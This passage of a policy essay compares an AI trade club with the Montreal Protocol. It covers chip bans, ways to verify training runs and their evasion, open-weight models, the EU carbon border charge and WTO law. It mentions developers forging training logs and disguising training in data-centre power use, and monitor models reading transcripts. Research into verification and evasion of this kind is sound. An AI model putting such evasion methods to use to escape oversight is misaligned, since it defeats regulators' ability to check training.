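A chip ban would also be easier to enforce at a border, because officials wouldn't have to trace what any model had helped to produce. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, and thinks a register could start with reports from six companies.

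The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need large amounts of compute. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan's account of the models Anthropic released in 2026 suggests that this is happening. Inspections could also take a long time to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but governments didn't agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield thinks an AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

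### What outsiders could prove about training

Both plans need evidence that developers follow the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that developers described their declared computing accurately and checking that nobody did undeclared computing.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
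| Signed records | Nobody has altered the records since the developer signed them | Whether they were true |
| Re-running parts of the training | The declared data and code produce the declared model | Whether anyone acted on warnings |
| Power meters | Training took place | Which model, and under what supervision |
| Records of data-centre traffic | Declared work accounts for all data going in and out | Whether the declared work included good oversight |
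| Inspectors and whistleblowers | What staff knew and did | Anything that staff hid successfully |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the data, code, settings and logs that a developer could sign and tie to the exact model it releases. An inspector could then re-run parts of the training and compare the results. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this could verify practically every property of a training run if the developer gave its full training record to a data centre that both sides trusted. However, *SciCheck* (2026) cites research in which a cheat could forge logs that passed an earlier check of this kind, using fewer resources than honest training would need.

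In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) designed a way to produce a stronger record by taking a fingerprint of the model at every update and replaying a random selection of updates. The record can show which data went into the model. On a model with two billion parameters, this made training up to 19% slower. The monitoring in the earlier example added about 6% to total compute, so at that rate proving what happened would add more overhead than overseeing it. The overhead could be quite different for a frontier model.

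Power meters don't depend on the developer's records. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often they raise false alarms about training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since done so in simulations, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method looks for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's power use. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. No developer would use that much extra compute to avoid a 6% monitoring cost, but one might to avoid a long delay.

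How much such methods could prove depends on the requirement. A two-week pause is probably the easiest to check, because a meter would show whether training had stopped in the declared data centre. Records and re-runs could in principle show whether a second model had read every transcript as required, since that model also runs on chips. Inspectors could test the model's competence by planting transcripts of bad behaviour, but they would need interviews and internal messages to find out whether staff acted on its warnings. Expert review is the hardest to check, because computing records don't show how carefully a person has read something.

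*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that trusted hardware devices could eventually verify whether a developer had trained a model in a particular way to follow a written "constitution", but describes how to do this as an open problem. Even perfect verification would not make a rule useful, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments still need to analyze separately whether a technical rule addresses the risk they care about.

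Undeclared training is a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short code for all traffic in and out of a data centre, which a developer would later have to match with its declared work. This works only in data centres that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as training needs fewer chips, enforcement will fail first at finding hidden data centres. They report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the earlier estimate, about 3,200 chips could reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a survey that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings housing only 15% of them. The survey looked only for large facilities,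 so a determined search would find more.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They were considering agreements between states that might cheat. Allies can start with less verification, because they have courts and regulators that already share information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that full-time inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

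### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights online ships nothing that customs officers could stop. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model would take up 800 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer in under two hours. Anyone with a copy can keep using it and give copies to others, whereas a smuggled cylinder of CFCs eventually runs out.

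A ban would also cost the developer little. The club's threat depends on the share of a developer's profit it can cut off, and a company that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it in any country. Chinese developers have released many of their strongest models this way.

Members could still regulate the cloud companies that host such models and the software companies that build on them. Officials could recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so a company could retrain the model slightly and rename it. Officials would then need tests of how closely two models resemble each other, and some results would be wrong.

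Such controls might keep an unapproved model out of most hospitals and banks, which have auditors and reputations to protect, but they would do little to stop a criminal from running it on rented chips. They would therefore shield careful developers from cheap competition more than they would shield the public from a dangerous model.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU already has a trade measure based on how foreign factories make things. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the greenhouse gases that producers released in making them. Steel from a coal-fired plant can be identical to steel from a cleaner one, so the charge depends on the factory's records, which an accredited verifier must check. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer already paid abroad.

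An importer without verified emissions figures has to use a default value, which the EU deliberately sets high. Suppose a factory releases 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the carbon price is €80. With verified figures, the importer would owe €120 per tonne of steel under the full charge, which the EU is phasing in until 2034. If the importer had to use a default of 2.2 tonnes plus a 10% mark-up, it would owe €194. A clean factory therefore has a reason to share its data.

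The paperwork was heavy. Importers had to file quarterly reports during a trial period that began in October 2023, and many struggled to get figures from their suppliers. In 2025 the EU exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. It estimated that this exempted about 90% of importers while still covering 99% of the emissions. An AI club could also exempt most companies, since a few developers account for most frontier models.

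The club could likewise presume that a model without an accepted assessor's report had no oversight during training, and charge its seller slightly more than the oversight would have cost. Members might be more willing to collect a charge than to cut off a model their banks relied on. A training charge would also be harder to avoid than a carbon charge. A steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, but a developer usually trains a single model for all its markets.

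However, a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, and oversight has no comparable unit. A charge would also let a rich developer pay and keep training models carelessly. That is tolerable for carbon, because a cut in emissions elsewhere offsets the extra tonne, but training one model carefully doesn't make another one safe.

### The legal tests

Russia opened a WTO complaint against the carbon charge in May 2025, and a country outside an AI club could challenge the club's trade measures in the same way. The WTO's goods agreement covers chips and devices, and its services agreement covers access to a model over the internet. Downloadable weights don't fit neatly into either. Trager and colleagues note that lawyers still debate how far trade law applies to AI, but assume that it applies.

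The equal-treatment rule that Article 4 seemed to break also applies to services. A government must also keep open the service sectors in which it has promised market access. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States on this point, finding that its ban on online gambling amounted to a quota of zero. A ban on an uncertified country's models could break the same market-access rule.

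The club would then need to rely on the exception for protecting human life or health, which the services agreement also contains. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI safety to easily qualify as an important goal. A training requirement could be harder to defend on the other three factors. The complaining country could ask for evidence that monitoring during training makes models safer, and suggest testing the finished model as a milder alternative.

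The shrimp–turtle dispute is the most useful precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government could, in principle, restrict shrimp imports because of how the shrimp were caught abroad. But it ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. The United States had demanded essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries. It had also rejected shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's home country was not certified. The United States then made the rules more flexible and offered negotiations, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

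A scheme that certifies only countries would shut out careful developers whose governments had not joined, just as the US shrimp ban wrongly shut out turtle-safe boats from uncertified countries. The club could avoid this by letting such developers apply for approval themselves if they admit the club's inspectors. Even then, the shrimp ruling would only partly support the scheme, because the United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources. That exception is easier to meet than the necessity test, and the services agreement does not contain it.

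International standards would also help justify technical rules for goods, as Trager and colleagues point out. But in 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-safe tuna standard as international, because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. Standards set by Amodei's coalition of democracies could be rejected for the same reason.

Governments may also act to protect their essential security interests, which is the usual defence of chip controls. But in 2019 a WTO panel found that a government can't decide for itself whether a war or other emergency in international relations exists, and in 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs. A security argument for AI trade measures would be easier to make against China than against Kenya.

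*Trade-Related Considerations in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (Forum on Trade, Environment & the SDGs, 2025), a note on the plastics treaty talks, reports that at least 15 environmental treaties restrict trade and that no WTO ruling has found a measure taken under such a treaty unlawful. This offers some reassurance, but countries have seldom brought such cases, and an agreement among a dozen allies would look less like a global consensus than a treaty with nearly 200 parties does.

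A government that loses a WTO case may not have to comply. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government can block a ruling by appealing it, as the United States did over steel. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and China have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves, so several likely club members are more exposed to binding rulings. For most countries, retaliation is probably a greater risk than a legal defeat.

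### A counterpart to the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid poorer countries the extra cost of doing without CFCs. A direct equivalent for AI would pay developers in those countries for the cost of oversight, which would be low. Monitoring would add about $8.4 million to the $140 million training run costed earlier, so the Multilateral Fund's first budget of $160 million would cover the monitoring of 19 such runs. An AI fund should pay only for oversight that an assessor has verified. Otherwise countries might attract careless developers in order to claim money for reforming them, much as some built CFC factories to be paid for closing them.

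Most poorer countries, however, have no frontier developer. They would mainly lose access to cheap or free models that the club had not approved. Replacing a free model with approved access for 10 million people, at $20 per person per year, would cost a government $200 million a year. A useful fund would therefore mostly subsidise access to approved models. It should also pay for inspectors and testing facilities, which the Forum on Trade, Environment & the SDGs identifies as particularly difficult for poorer countries under the proposed plastics treaty.

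Belfield would require his agency to share AI's benefits as well as monitor its risks. He describes French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries. Trager and colleagues also want the safe technology shared internationally.

None of this would do much to persuade China, which can pay for its own monitoring but lacks advanced chips. Payments helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol, and the closest counterpart for AI would be access to those chips in return for verified oversight. But the United States withholds them for military reasons that would remain even with better oversight.

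### How far the precedent holds

The Montreal Protocol succeeded under favourable conditions, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI moves faster and has more immediate effects on competition.

The concentrated chip supply chain is the strongest reason to think such measures could work for AI. CFCs were much easier to make than AI chips, which is why South Korea could expect to become self-sufficient. A non-party that lost access to AI chips would take far longer to replace them.

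A country has more to gain from staying outside an AI club than it had from staying outside the Montreal Protocol. DuPont earned little from CFCs, whereas frontier models are the main business of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Replacing CFCs also got cheaper every year, but overseeing AI could get more expensive as models do more work that people can't check, unless research on scalable oversight keeps up.

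China has its own frontier developers, which makes it a more formidable outsider than any country that hesitated over the Montreal Protocol. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months and notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took around four months to construct. An outsider that got enough chips could therefore catch up before the club agreed on a response.

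Josephine Schwab, who leads research on AI governance at Arcadia Impact, is more hopeful about the analogy. She argues that Montreal worked because scientists gave governments specific, measurable indicators, and she wants AI agreements to use market access or legal liability to discourage staying out. But she acknowledges that AI's rapid development makes benchmarks hard to set. This is a serious weakness for a training requirement. Governments could measure CFCs in tonnes, and scientists discovered the illegal production in China by sampling the air. Nobody can detect careless training that way, and experts don't yet agree on how much oversight is enough.

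The precedent therefore supports a much narrower measure than Article 4. Members could require large sellers of AI services and software to use approved models, and could make chip exports depend on oversight. They should exclude goods that a model merely helped to produce. Members would benefit from stopping careless rivals from undercutting careful developers, so outsiders would have reason to believe that members would enforce the restrictions. The measure probably wouldn't persuade China to join, but it would have a better chance with countries that, like South Korea in 1992, depend on the members' exports or markets. The United Arab Emirates, for example, wants American chips for its data centres and has already signed the September call for common standards.
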